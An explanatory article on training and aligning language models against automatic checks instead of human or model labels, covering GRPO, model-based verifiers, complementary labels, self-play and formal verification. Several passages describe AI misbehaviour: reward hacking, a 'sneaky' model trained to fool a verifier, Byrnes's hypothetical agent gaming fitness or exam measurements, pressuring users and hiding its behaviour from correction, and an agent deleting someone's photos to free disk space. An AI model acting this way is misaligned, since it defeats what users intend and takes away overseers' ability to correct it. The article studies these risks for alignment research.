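# Aligning AI with automatic checks instead of human or model labels

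## What it means to supervise an AI system without labels

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, within the limits those people intend. Developers usually align large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, by training them on judgements. A person or a second model compares two of the model's answers and picks the better one, and training then makes answers like it more likely. A label is a judgement of this kind, that a particular output is right, wrong, better or worse.

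An automatic check is a program that accepts, rejects or scores an output without a fresh judgement by a person or a model. It can run code against tests, put a formal proof through a proof checker, or compare a number with a stored answer. Training against automatic checks was already common for mathematics and code when *RLPR* (2025) proposed extending it to other fields. Whether alignment could also rely on such checks depends a good deal on what counts as working without labels, and researchers use the word "verifiable" for very different kinds of signals.

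### How a reward changes a model

A language model generates text by sampling one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from a probability distribution, so it can give different answers to the same question. Reinforcement learning uses this variation. The training software samples several answers, gives each a numerical score called the reward, and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The reward is the only information about the quality of the answers that the software uses to make this adjustment.

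A widely used version is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which a team at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Take a mathematics question to which the model writes eight answers. The check gives 1 to an answer equivalent to the stored one and 0 to any other, the rule set out in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026). Suppose it accepts two of the eight. The group's mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus that mean:

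- each accepted answer: 1 − 0.25 = +0.75
- each rejected answer: 0 − 0.25 = −0.25

The update raises the probability of every token in the two accepted answers and lowers the probability of every token in the other six, a third as strongly. The advantages sum to zero. DeepSeek's version also divides them by the group's standard deviation, about 0.43 here, which gives roughly +1.73 for the accepted answers and −0.58 for the others. A clipping rule limits how much any one update can gain by changing a token's probability, and a penalty grows as the model drifts from a reference copy of itself.

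PPO, the older algorithm from which GRPO descends, needs a second network to estimate how good an answer to expect, and that network is typically about as large as the model being trained. GRPO uses the group's average instead. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the advantage as depending entirely on an answer's value relative to its peers. So if the check accepts all eight answers, or none, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) keeps only samples with a nonzero advantage for this reason.

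A check can accept an output that does not do what people wanted (a false acceptance) or reject one that does (a false rejection). Suppose one of the two accepted answers is wrong. By the same arithmetic, a perfect check would have accepted only the correct answer, giving it +0.875 and the wrong one −0.125. The faulty check gives both +0.75, so training reinforces the error as strongly as the correct solution. In a false rejection, a correct answer is marked 0 and gets −0.25, the same as the failures. The algorithm does not discount doubtful rewards, which *DeepSeekMath* lists as an open weakness of all the methods it compares.

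After such training, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model improved from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. When the model answered each problem many times, its most common answer was right more often than before training, but the chance that at least one answer was right did not improve. The team thought training had made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce. This was one small model in 2024, and the result may not hold for later and longer training runs.

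### Where the reward comes from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a network that predicts which answer people would prefer. The reward model then scores answers from the model being trained. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback works the same way, except that a model makes the comparisons. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check scores each answer.

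GRPO works with any of these. *DeepSeekMath* itself took the score from a reward model, which the team had trained on verdicts from a rule about correct answers. So a developer who used GRPO may or may not have used any labels in training.

Developers also mix the sources within one model. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an openly available model, describes using task-specific verifiers for some prompts and a generative reward model for the rest. The reward model is a language model that compares each response with a fixed reference response, and it was trained on curated human-style preference pairs. During that training, the reward model received less reward when it reached the right preference through faulty reasoning, as judged by another model. In a short trial, this penalty improved results on every benchmark by 0.5% to 3%.

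### Alignment is not the same as capability

A higher score on mathematics problems is evidence of capability, while alignment concerns what a system does with the capability it has. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) call a system capable of a task if a modest intervention, such as a little further training on good examples, would make it perform well. They call it misaligned if it is capable in that sense but performs poorly when someone simply asks it to do the task.

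That definition covers the half of alignment that concerns doing the task, but not the limits on how the agent does it. An agent that frees disk space by deleting the only copy of someone's photographs has shown capability and completed the task, but the owner would not call it aligned. A check on free disk space would still accept the result.

In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk on experiments from his time at OpenAI, Leike (2024) claimed that a method that elicited everything a model can do would also help a great deal against deception. He called the claim bold and invited disagreement. His main reason was that developers use models as monitors and reward models, and a monitor working at full ability should catch an agent of similar size. His argument depends on the assumption that detecting bad conduct is easier than producing it, which nobody has shown in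 general.

### Why labels run short

Bowman and colleagues use the term *scalable oversight* for the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the relevant skills. The practical difficulty is supervising reliably when the supervisors can't judge the work unaided.

Cost is one reason to avoid labels. Leike started from the premise that developers can currently pay people to say which response is better or whether a statement is true, but that this will stop working as tasks get harder. Careful labelling also doesn't guarantee correct labels. *DeepSeekMath* puts the error rate at about 20% in PRM800K, a set of step-by-step judgements on mathematical solutions by well-trained annotators.

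Expertise is a harder limit. Bowman and colleagues gave small groups of non-experts 100 questions from each of two benchmarks. They left out one of the five people in each group, who had done far better alone than the others. Without help, the remaining four in one group scored 57% on specialised exam questions, and the four in the other scored 49% on questions about a 5,000-word story, with five minutes per question. With a chat assistant that made frequent mistakes, participants beat the assistant alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. People can evidently get useful work out of an unreliable model. But the researchers knew how well the participants had done only because both benchmarks came with answers, which would not be available in the situation the experiment is meant to imitate.

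Judges can also be persuaded, and training on their approval encourages this because an answer that looks right earns as much reward as one that is right. One experiment in Leike's talk deliberately created this pressure by training a "sneaky" model to write wrong solutions to school mathematics problems and get a small verifier model to accept them. It also trained an "honest" model, whose solutions had to be both right and convincing. Over the rounds of training, people with 45 seconds per problem became better at telling right solutions from wrong ones. When the researchers instead trained the honest model on correctness alone, people became worse at it. The problems were easy and the models small, so the size of the effect means little. Its direction still matters because a program can check whether such solutions are correct, and the result shows that training on this kind of check can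 raise the share of right answers while making the answers harder for people to judge.

Automatic checks are attractive because a computer can run them as often as training requires, and a confident tone does not affect the results. Leike also pointed to a limit. One question he thought worth answering was whether a person came to harm during a long series of actions by an agent, but he did not want to run the actions to find out.

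### Sorting the signals called "verifiable"

What separates these signals is where the knowledge in them comes from.

| Signal | Source of the knowledge | What people supply | Is it a label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker, game rules, measured outcome | Logic, the rules, events in the world | The statement to prove, the choice of game or measurement | No |
| Tests written by people | The test writer's idea of correct behaviour | Inputs and expected results | Partly |
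| Stored reference answer | Whoever worked out the answer | One answer per question | Yes, paid for in advance |
| Rubric or model-based verifier | The judging model | Criteria or a reference | Yes, a model's label |

A proof checker can accept a proof that no person has read, of a theorem that no person knew how to prove. Similarly, the rules of chess determine who won a game, and a rainfall forecast can be compared with the rain that falls. These checks provide information that nobody needed to have beforehand. DeepSeek has applied GRPO to ordinary written mathematics and, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* reports, to formal theorem proving. A check can still accept a wrong answer, typically because the formal statement or the measured quantity differs from what people meant by it.

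Tests for code lie between labels and label-free checks. A test that the output list is in ascending order expresses a rule that applies to any input, whereas a test that a particular input gives 42 contains an answer somebody worked out, and the program only compares the output with it. In both cases, the test writer chose which inputs to try, so code can pass every test and still fail on an input nobody thought of.

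A stored reference answer is still a label, but it is attached to the question, and a program reuses it to score every answer the model samples. *DeepSeekMath* had around 144,000 training questions and sampled 64 answers to each, so a single pass would produce over nine million answers to score. One reference per question would cover them all. But someone had to know the answer to every question, and known answers become scarce as the work gets harder.

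Several methods that remove the verifier still depend on reference answers. *RLPR* replaces the program that compares answers with a reward equal to the probability that the model gives to the reference answer. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang et al., 2026) extends reference-based rewards to open-ended writing and presents the result as a path to "general-purpose LLM alignment". Any alignment such a method achieves must come largely from the people or models that wrote the references.

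Rubrics again require a judgement of each individual output. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) breaks an instruction into a checklist and sets the reward to the fraction of items that a response satisfies. The checklist resembles a suite of unit tests, but a language model decides whether each item holds, so each verdict is a model's label under the definition given above. The paper notes that these verdicts may be noisy and that partial credit can reward an incomplete response.

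Researchers do not apply this boundary consistently. *Step 3.5 Flash* classifies a model that compares responses with a fixed reference as a *non-verifiable* reward. Other researchers also use a model to compare answers with a reference, but call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

### A verifier that is itself a model

The clearest example of the latter is *Crossing the Reward Bridge* by Su, Yu and colleagues (2026), who started from the problem that simple rules can check only a limited range of answers. In the 2025 preprint, they found that only 60.3% of the mathematics problems in their exam data had a single numerical answer that a rule could check. For questions across many subjects, the share was 45.4%. An exact-match rule wrongly rejects "heart attack" when the stored answer is "myocardial infarction".

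Their remedy was to have a language model read the question, the reference answer and the last line of the response, and decide whether the two answers match. The reward can be the verdict itself, 1 or 0, or a "soft" score between them, which is the probability the verifier gives to the verdict 1. To reduce the computation needed, they collected 160,000 verdicts from a 72-billion-parameter model and trained a 7-billion-parameter model to reproduce them. How much that training mattered depended on the learning algorithm. With an off-the-shelf 7-billion-parameter model as the verifier, the system's accuracy on their test of college-level questions fell from 15.0% to 10.9% when it was trained with the REINFORCE algorithm. With GRPO and the same verifier, it reached 27.1%.

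GRPO reached 30.3% on that test with the trained verifier and soft scores, compared with 22.6% with the exact-match rule. The gap widened as the training set grew from 20,000 to 100,000 questions. Accuracy fell from 26.2% to 16.9% with the rule, while it rose from 30.8% to 35.0% with the trained verifier.

These figures need some care because the judge that scored the test answers was the same 72-billion-parameter model that supplied the verifier's training verdicts, so the evaluation was not independent of the reward. Su and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with those of another company's model and, on 500 answers, with people's, and found strong agreement. But the reference answers were short, about four words for the college-level questions. On established benchmarks outside the training data, the advantage over the rule was much smaller, at 50.6% against 49.6% in mathematics and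 34.0% against 31.7% on general questions.

The method saves much of the labeling work but still depends on labels. Experts had already written the reference answers for examinations. A model serving as the verifier then judges only the final line of each output, so it will accept a right answer that rests on bad reasoning. *Reinforcing General Reasoning Without Verifiers* (2026) lists other drawbacks of using a model as the verifier: the method relies on a strong judge, the model takes up memory, and it is exposed to reward hacking, where training finds outputs that earn the reward but defeat its purpose.

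### Experts who can only rule answers out

Reference answers require someone who knows the answer. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) ask what can be done when nobody knows it because the question crosses several specialities. A cardiologist who cannot name a patient's disease may still be able to say with confidence that it is not cardiovascular. Yin and colleagues call this a complementary label, which marks one option as wrong and leaves the rest open.

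Their protocol assigns one expert to each of the K possible answers, picks an expert at random for each question and asks only whether the answer lies in that expert's field. A "yes" gives an ordinary label and a "no" gives a complementary one. A program can then count how often an AI system avoids the options that experts have ruled out. The raw count flatters the system, since a wrong answer usually avoids the excluded option too. If A is the system's true accuracy, it avoids the excluded option whenever it is right, and when it is wrong it does so with probability (K − 2)/(K − 1). Writing q for the overall rate of avoidance and solving for A gives

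A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

With four options and an avoidance rate of 90%, the estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. The estimate is right on average, provided the choice of expert is random.

For a question with K options and a system with accuracy A, matching the precision of ordinary labels takes 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many complementary labels. That is 3.5 times as many for four options and a system that is right 80% of the time, and 71 times as many for sixteen options and a system that is right 20% of the time. When Yin and colleagues tested this on financial reports from sixteen industries, the estimate from complementary labels had a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points, against 7 for ordinary labels alone, even with fifteen complementary labels for each ordinary one. On medical abstracts the two estimates were close, at 68.8% and 70.4%.

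The signal also worked for improving systems. Two programs that search for better ways to combine language model calls used it as their score, and the combinations they found beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks. The researchers reported whichever of two versions of the signal did better, which may overstate the improvement. A more serious limitation is that Yin and colleagues generated the "not this" answers from benchmarks whose correct answers they already had, rather than collecting them from specialists such as cardiologists. The mathematics doesn't depend on where these labels come from, but the researchers didn't test how reliably real specialists rule out answers or how often their fields overlap. The method also requires questions with a fixed list of options, which excludes most of what an AI agent does.

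### Who chose the check

AI systems are often trained without a judgement on each output, using stored answers, unit tests, proof checkers, or complementary labels that experts have already given. They are rarely trained without any human judgement at all. Yin and colleagues observe that RLVR, like RLHF, depends on people who can supervise the work or design verifiers for it. Even when the knowledge comes from logic or from the world, someone chose which theorem or measurement mattered and decided that an output that passed was good enough to reinforce.

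When judgement goes into writing an automatic check instead of labelling each output, a single mistake can affect many outputs. An annotator who misjudges an answer produces one wrong label, which other annotators may outvote. A wrong reference answer affects how every sample for its question is graded, and a mistake in the checking rule extends to every question the rule is used on.

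## The case that automatic checking is the supervision that scales

The main argument for automatic checks is their reach, which is also why a mistake in a checking rule is so damaging. People write a rule once, and a program can then apply it to millions of outputs, while human labelling takes more time with every output. Supporters therefore expect AI to progress fastest where a program can judge the outputs, and some expect safety benefits too.

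### Tasks that are easier to check than to do

The best-known form of the argument comes from the AI researcher Jason Wei. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (Wei, 2025) starts from the observation that many tasks take much longer to do than to check. A sudoku can take a long time to solve, but anyone can quickly see whether a finished grid is right. Other tasks take about as much effort to check as to do. For example, checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers means doing the addition again. Sometimes checking takes longer. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in one sentence, but it would take years to find out whether the diet is good for people.

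Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He expects AI to solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. He breaks verifiability into five properties:

- objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is
- speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds
- scalability: many checks can run at the same time
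- low noise: the verdict follows the real quality of the solution as closely as possible
- continuous reward: the check can rank solutions to the same problem instead of only passing or failing them

The reasoning behind the law is that a neural network learns through many small updates. Fast checks allow more updates, and accurate checks put more information into each one. As evidence, Wei points out that nearly all popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years have the first four properties, and that AI has solved most of them. This evidence is weaker than it seems because, as he also notes, a benchmark without those properties would struggle to become popular. Popular benchmarks therefore include few tasks that are hard to check, so they can't show how AI would have done on such tasks. The condition that a task be "possible to solve" also makes the law hard to refute, since a supporter can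 always say that an unsolved task was impossible.

For alignment, low noise is the hardest property to achieve. The check on free disk space is fast, a computer can run any number of copies of it, and the number of bytes freed gives a continuous reward, but the check would still reward the agent that deleted the photographs. Wei's law gives a reason to expect that AI will become good at whatever the check measures, whether or not that is the right thing to measure.

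Wei also argues that people can make a task easier to check by doing some of the work beforehand. A competition problem becomes trivial to check once someone has written the answer key, and a good set of test cases saves a reviewer from reading every submitted program line by line. Preparation helps only partly in his example of the request "Name a Dutch soccer player", where a list of famous players would confirm many answers but a less famous player would still need looking up. It works best when the person preparing can foresee the acceptable answers.

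Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, reached a similar view in *Verifiability* (2025) by comparing AI with earlier computing. In the 1980s, computers automated work whose steps people could write down, such as bookkeeping. Karpathy argues that neural networks automate work whose results a program can verify, because a network can practise it. Practice requires an environment that is *resettable*, so that the network can start a new attempt, *efficient*, so that it can make many attempts, and *rewardable*, so that an automated process can score each one. For other work, developers have to rely on imitation or hope that skills generalise from tasks that meet these conditions.

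Wei's five properties don't include resettability. A model can retry an algebra problem a thousand times without consequences, but an agent can't take back an email it has sent to a customer. Developers can let the agent practise in a simulation, but then the checks measure only its conduct there. Karpathy's examples of rapid progress also show that a verifiable goal isn't necessarily a valuable one. Alongside mathematics and code, he lists the time people spend watching videos. A program can measure viewing time exactly, but that doesn't show whether the viewers are better off.

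### The cost of a verdict

Suppose a developer has 10,000 training problems and samples 64 answers to each, as *DeepSeekMath* did. One pass through the set produces 640,000 answers to check. An expert who spends a minute on each would need about 10,700 hours, or more than five years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year. A program that takes one second per answer would need about 178 hours on a single processor and less than two hours on a hundred. Generating the answers takes the same amount of compute either way.

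Real training runs can be larger. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on DeepSeek's reasoning models, describes a run in which each step used 32 questions with 16 answers to each, or 512 answers. The run lasted 10,400 steps, so it produced about 5.3 million scored answers. At a minute per answer, one expert working full time would have needed around 44 years to score them.

This comparison overstates the advantage of automatic checks, because RLHF also scores answers at machine speed, using a reward model. DeepSeek used reward models for qualities it had no automatic check for. It trained one on 66,000 preference pairs judged by a language model, and another on 106,000 prompts with responses marked safe or unsafe.

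The stronger argument for automatic checks is that developers can train models against them for longer. The DeepSeek team chose not to use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen models learn to exploit them in large training runs. It did add preference-based rewards in the last reinforcement learning stage of its final model, but for only 400 of the 1,700 steps, because it had found that more steps could lead to reward hacking. This is one company's experience, and models can also learn to exploit a faulty checking program. But it suggests that judgments that stay reliable over millions of attempts are scarce, and a reward model may not provide them even if it is cheap to run.

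### Models that write their own exercises

A program can score millions of answers, but someone still has to write the questions and a dependable test of success. This can be slow for agents that act in a software environment. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) cites an earlier project that spent five months of human effort generating its data.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a model write its own questions. A single language model plays two roles, a proposer that writes exercises and a solver that attempts them. The proposer writes a short program in the language Python and an input for it. Python then runs the program and records the output. These three items allow three kinds of exercise:

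- deduction: given the program and the input, predict the output
- abduction: given the program and the output, find an input that produces it
- induction: given some inputs with their outputs and a short description, write the program

Python also checks the answers. In abduction, any input that produces the right output passes, since several may. In induction, the solver sees only half of the examples, and its program has to work on the others too, which discourages it from just listing the examples it was given. Before an exercise enters the training set, the system checks that the program runs without errors, uses no packages from a list of risky ones, and gives the same output when run twice.

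The proposer earns a higher reward for harder exercises, provided the solver succeeds at least once. If the solver succeeds on a fraction *r* of its attempts, the proposer's reward is 1 − *r*, except that it is 0 when every attempt fails. With eight attempts, an exercise solved twice earns 0.75 and one solved six times earns 0.25. The proposer therefore learns to write exercises that the solver can solve only some of the time, and they get harder as the solver improves.

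Zhao and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter coding model and a single example program, which returned its input unchanged. Training raised the model's average across coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model, trained on 57,000 curated mathematics problems, averaged 48.6. Larger models gained more, with the improvement rising from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion.

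The results were weaker with a model from another family, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which gained 3.2 points from the self-written exercises, compared with 4.5 from curated mathematics problems. So the method may depend on what the starting model has already learned from human text and code. The Llama version also occasionally wrote chains of reasoning that the researchers found concerning, and they called for more work on safety during training. The reward depended on the format and the answer, so it did little to discourage such passages.

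Researchers have since applied the idea to other checkers. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), a model writes easier problems related to ones the solver has failed, and the proof checker Lean 4 checks each attempt. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) applies the idea to optimisation, which means finding the best choice under stated constraints. The proposer writes a problem in words, along with a mathematical version and code to solve it. The solver sees only the words and has to reconstruct the mathematical version, which standard optimisation software then solves. *Explorer-Zero* extends the method to agents whose actions change their environment. Its proposer explores the environment, then writes a task and the checks on the environment's state that determine whether an attempt succeeded.

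In these extensions, the check can again differ from what somebody meant, a problem that *Absolute Zero* largely avoids because the right answer in most of its exercises is a fact about what a Python program does. When a problem is posed in words, the proposer's description may omit a constraint that appears in the mathematical version, and a solver that understood the description perfectly can then fail. In *Explorer-Zero*, the proposer also writes the definition of success, which a human test writer would otherwise do. Letting a model define success can save months of work when the goal is skill at using software, but when the goal is conduct that people would approve of, the definition is the part they have most reason to write themselves.

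### What training on checkable problems has achieved

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. The rewards depended only on whether the final answer was correct and whether the response followed a set format. During training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of sixteen answers raised this to 86.7%. Both final scores are well above the average for human competitors, though later systems have scored higher.

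The model's responses also grew longer, and it began to recheck its work and try alternative approaches, although no reward specifically encouraged either habit. Part of the improvement came from raising the limit on response length. Accuracy jumped when the team doubled that limit after 8,200 steps.

Automatic scoring can also lead to solutions that nobody had found before. Wei's example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes candidate solutions, scores them and tries to improve on the best. One of its problems was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons with sides of length one. Wei notes that such a system in effect overfits to a single problem, which is harmless when only that problem matters. In alignment, though, an agent that behaves well only in the situations a program has scored is of little use, and these results don't show whether good behavior carries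 over to other situations.

These results are about capability, not alignment, and the development of R1 shows the difference. R1-Zero was weak at tasks such as writing, and its responses were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. DeepSeek addressed the language mixing with an automatic check, a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. This slightly reduced performance but made the reasoning easier to read. For helpfulness and harmlessness, DeepSeek used its reward models, which depend on labels.

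| Benchmark | R1-Zero | R1 before its last training stage | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics), % correct | 77.9 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces (programming), percentile | 80.4 | 92.1 | 96.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred responses), % | 24.7 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (preferred responses), % | 53.6 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

R1-Zero was already close to the final model in competition mathematics, but far behind it on the two benchmarks that measure which responses a judge prefers. Scores on those two benchmarks rose sharply in the last stage, when DeepSeek added the preference-based rewards. That stage still used automatic checks, so the figures don't separate the effects of the checks from those of the preference-based rewards. A judge's preference is also only a rough measure of alignment.

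DeepSeek rated R1's safety as moderate, about level with that of OpenAI's GPT-4o. It warned that users could trick the model into giving dangerous instructions, such as plans for making explosives, and that better reasoning made such plans more workable. The reasoning that helped R1 solve checkable problems therefore also increased the harm that a safety failure could do.

### Rewards from measured consequences

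In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton want to extend automatic checking well beyond puzzles and code. They distinguish a reward based on human *prejudgement* from a *grounded* reward, which comes from the consequences of an action. An expert who rates a cake recipe after reading it is prejudging, while a person who eats the cake and reports that it was good is giving grounded feedback. Grounded feedback can still require a human verdict each time, so it doesn't always save labour, but many of their examples need only a measurement, such as a resting heart rate, an exam result or the strength of a new material.

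Silver and Sutton argue mainly that human raters limit what a system can learn, because they can't reward a good strategy that they fail to recognise. A system trained only to match experts of 300 years ago would have reasoned about physics in Newton's terms, however much data it had. People needed experiments to get further. Their leading modern example is AlphaProof, which started with around 100,000 formal proofs from human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

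No single measurement captures everything a user might want, so Silver and Sutton suggest a reward that adapts. If a user asked for help getting fitter, a neural network would combine heart rate, sleep and step counts into a score, and the user's satisfaction would adjust how the network combines them. A small amount of human feedback could then guide a large amount of automatic learning. They argue that people could also correct a bad reward by trial and error, so that if a system made paperclips to a degree that caused concern, signs of that concern would change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They acknowledge that this would not guarantee perfect alignment, and that people would have fewer opportunities to intervene when autonomous agents pursue long-term goals.

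This plan is in some tension with the rest of the case for automatic checking. The consequences that matter most tend to arrive slowly and only once, so they fail both Wei's test of speed and Karpathy's test of resettability. An agent can attempt a proof many times in an afternoon, but a patient's health over a particular year can be observed only once. Silver and Sutton regard the slowness of the physical world as a possible safety benefit because it may limit how fast AI systems improve themselves, but it would also limit how much supervision this kind of reward could provide.

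Steven Byrnes, who researches the alignment of reinforcement learning agents, agrees that powerful systems of this kind are coming but thinks the proposal leaves the central problem unsolved. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025), he asks how a capable agent could raise each of the suggested rewards. It could increase a step count by attaching the user's fitness tracker to a paint shaker, improve a Spanish exam result by bribing the examiner, or, if the reward includes the user's satisfaction, pressure the user into reporting it. All these measurements come from the real world, but each can rise while what it is meant to measure stays the same or gets worse.

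Byrnes doesn't think an adaptive reward solves this. A system might be able to choose among rewards that combine a hundred different measurements, but a better method of choosing doesn't help if every combination would lead a capable agent to behave dangerously. Silver and Sutton would presumably answer that people can keep correcting the combination as problems appear. Byrnes accepts that developers fix faulty rewards this way today, by watching what an agent does, changing the reward and training again. But he argues that an agent good enough at planning would treat the correction as one more obstacle, and might hide its behaviour to avoid it.

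The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether people would notice a bad reward while they could still change it. Neither side has experimental evidence about agents as capable as the ones they describe. Byrnes's examples are hypothetical, and they fall well short of supporting his prediction that such agents would be indifferent to human life. He limits that prediction to systems that learn their goals mainly through reinforcement learning, since he thinks today's chatbots get much of their friendliness from imitating human text. His narrower point, that someone still has to decide which measured consequences to reward, is harder to dismiss, and Silver and Sutton only sketch how to make that choice safely.

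### Whether checking really is easier than producing

Wei's law covers only tasks that are easy to check, so its importance for alignment depends on how common such tasks are. Supporters often appeal to the intuition that checking work is generally easier than producing it. Computer science gives this some support, because for many problems a correct answer can come with a short certificate, extra material that lets a program confirm the answer quickly. For example, to confirm that 1,022,117 is the product of two primes, a program given only that number must search for its factors, which can be impractical for numbers hundreds of digits long. If the program is also given the factors, 1,009 and 1,013, it can just multiply them and test that each is prime.

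NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a program can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems are much harder to solve than to check, although nobody has proved it. But NP is defined by easy checking, so this belief gives no reason to think that an arbitrary task, such as giving good advice or running a company responsibly, is also easy to check.

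The general claim that checking is easier than producing also has a simple counterexample. A program *halts* if it eventually stops running. Anyone can write one that does, such as a single line that prints a word. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly decide, for every program it might receive, whether that program halts.

The obvious reply is that the producer in this example has to write only one program of their own choosing, whereas the checker has to deal with every program that anyone could submit. The checker's job is much easier if it is allowed to refuse programs. It could accept only programs made of simple instructions with no loops or recursive calls, which always halt, or it could require each submission to include a proof that the program halts. Such a checker would never accept a program that runs forever, but it would turn away many that do halt.

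How much this reply helps depends on the claim being checked. If a reviewer finds a security flaw in some software, others can often confirm it by carrying out the attack. But neither a single demonstration nor fixing each flaw that turns up can establish that the software has no flaws, because that claim covers every possible attack. Many safety claims are of this harder kind, such as the claim that a plan contains no hidden harmful step.

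Optimists about delegating work to AI argue that supervisors don't need to catch everything. Auditors find some frauds with far less effort than it took to commit them, and a reasonable chance of detection can be enough to make delegation worthwhile. AI systems could also do much of the searching for flaws, leaving people to confirm the results. Sceptics respond that the most successful deceptions would go unnoticed, so a shortage of known examples proves little. Researchers can settle part of this dispute by asking reviewers to judge software, then attacking it to see which flaws the reviewers missed.

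Checking answers during training is harder than reviewing a colleague's work. A manager sees a limited number of submissions, usually from someone trying to do the job properly. The checks used to train R1-Zero had to score about 5.3 million answers, and the algorithm made whatever passed more likely to appear again. A rare kind of wrong answer that a check accepts can therefore become common without anyone intending it. Rejecting every doubtful answer also causes a problem, because under GRPO the model learns nothing from a question when all its attempts fail. So a strict check is useful for training only if the model can already produce, at least sometimes, a correct answer in a form that the check can confirm.

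## The case for machine-checked proofs against a written specification

A machine-checked proof is the strictest kind of certificate, because a program checks every step and rejects the whole proof if one fails. The proof's writer therefore doesn't need to be careful or honest. Supporters of formal verification, the practice of proving that a program or system meets a written specification, want to use such proofs to get reliable work from AI systems they don't trust. Tegmark (2025) proposes in *Provably Safe AI* that an untrusted model should search for a program and its proof, and that a small checker should inspect the proof. He says the checker needs only 300 lines of Python.

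### How a proof assistant checks a theorem

A proof assistant is software for writing and checking proofs in a formal language. Checking a theorem in Lean, a widely used one, takes four steps:

1. Someone writes the theorem as a formal statement, such as "for every natural number n, 0 + n = n".
2. A person or a model writes a proof script, a list of commands such as "use induction on n".
3. Lean runs the script and builds a proof term, a full record of the argument in which every step cites a definition, an axiom, a rule of logic or an earlier theorem.
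4. The kernel, a small part of Lean, goes through the term and confirms that each step is valid and that the last one gives exactly the original statement.

The theorem that 0 + n = n for every natural number n can be proved from Lean's definition of addition, which has two rules, a + 0 = a and a + (k + 1) = (a + k) + 1. For n = 0, the first rule gives 0 + 0 = 0. If 0 + k = k for some k, the second rule gives 0 + (k + 1) = (0 + k) + 1, which equals k + 1. So the theorem holds for 0, and whenever it holds for one number it holds for the next. Lean's kernel can therefore verify the theorem for infinitely many numbers by checking this proof, without testing any examples.

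Only the fourth step has to be trusted. A model can guess at the script, and a faulty command in the third step can at worst produce a term that the kernel rejects. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) calls proof writing one of the best uses of language models because a hallucinated proof fails the check and the model has to try again.

### The same method for programs

For a program, the theorem is that its output meets the specification on every permitted input. The programming language Dafny has this kind of checking built in. A programmer writes the conditions inputs must satisfy (preconditions) after the word *requires*, and the conditions outputs must satisfy (postconditions) after *ensures*.

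Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *AxDafny*, give the example of a program that adds the whole numbers from 0 to n. It requires n ≥ 0 and ensures that the result s equals n(n + 1)/2. A loop raises a counter i from 0 to n, adding i to s each time. Dafny can't follow the loop for every possible n, so the programmer supplies an *invariant*, a fact that stays true throughout. Here it is s = i(i + 1)/2, with i between 0 and n. Dafny then has to establish four things:

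- the invariant holds at the start, where i and s are both 0
- one pass preserves it, because i(i + 1)/2 + (i + 1) = (i + 1)(i + 2)/2
- when the loop ends, i = n, so the invariant becomes the required result
- the loop does end, because n − i shrinks on every pass

Dafny passes these conditions to a solver, a program that looks for values that would make a formula false. If the solver shows that no such values exist, Dafny accepts the program. Otherwise, it reports which condition it couldn't prove and can sometimes give a counterexample. A Dafny user therefore has to trust the solver, which is a much larger program than Lean's kernel.

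### A sorting function that returns an empty list

Suppose a developer asks for a sorting function and writes one postcondition, that each item in the output is no larger than any item after it. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no pair of items that could be out of order. The verifier correctly accepts a proof that the program meets the specification.

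Repairing the specification takes several attempts. For the input 3, 1, 3, the only right answer is 1, 3, 3.

| What the specification requires | A wrong output it still accepts |
|---|---|
| Items in order | the empty list |
| Items in order, same length as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| As above, and the same values appear, ignoring repeats | 1, 1, 3 |
| Items in order, and each value appears as often as in the input | none |

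The last version fully specifies the output but sets no requirement for speed. A program could satisfy it by trying every possible arrangement until it reached one in order, and 20 items have more than two quintillion arrangements.

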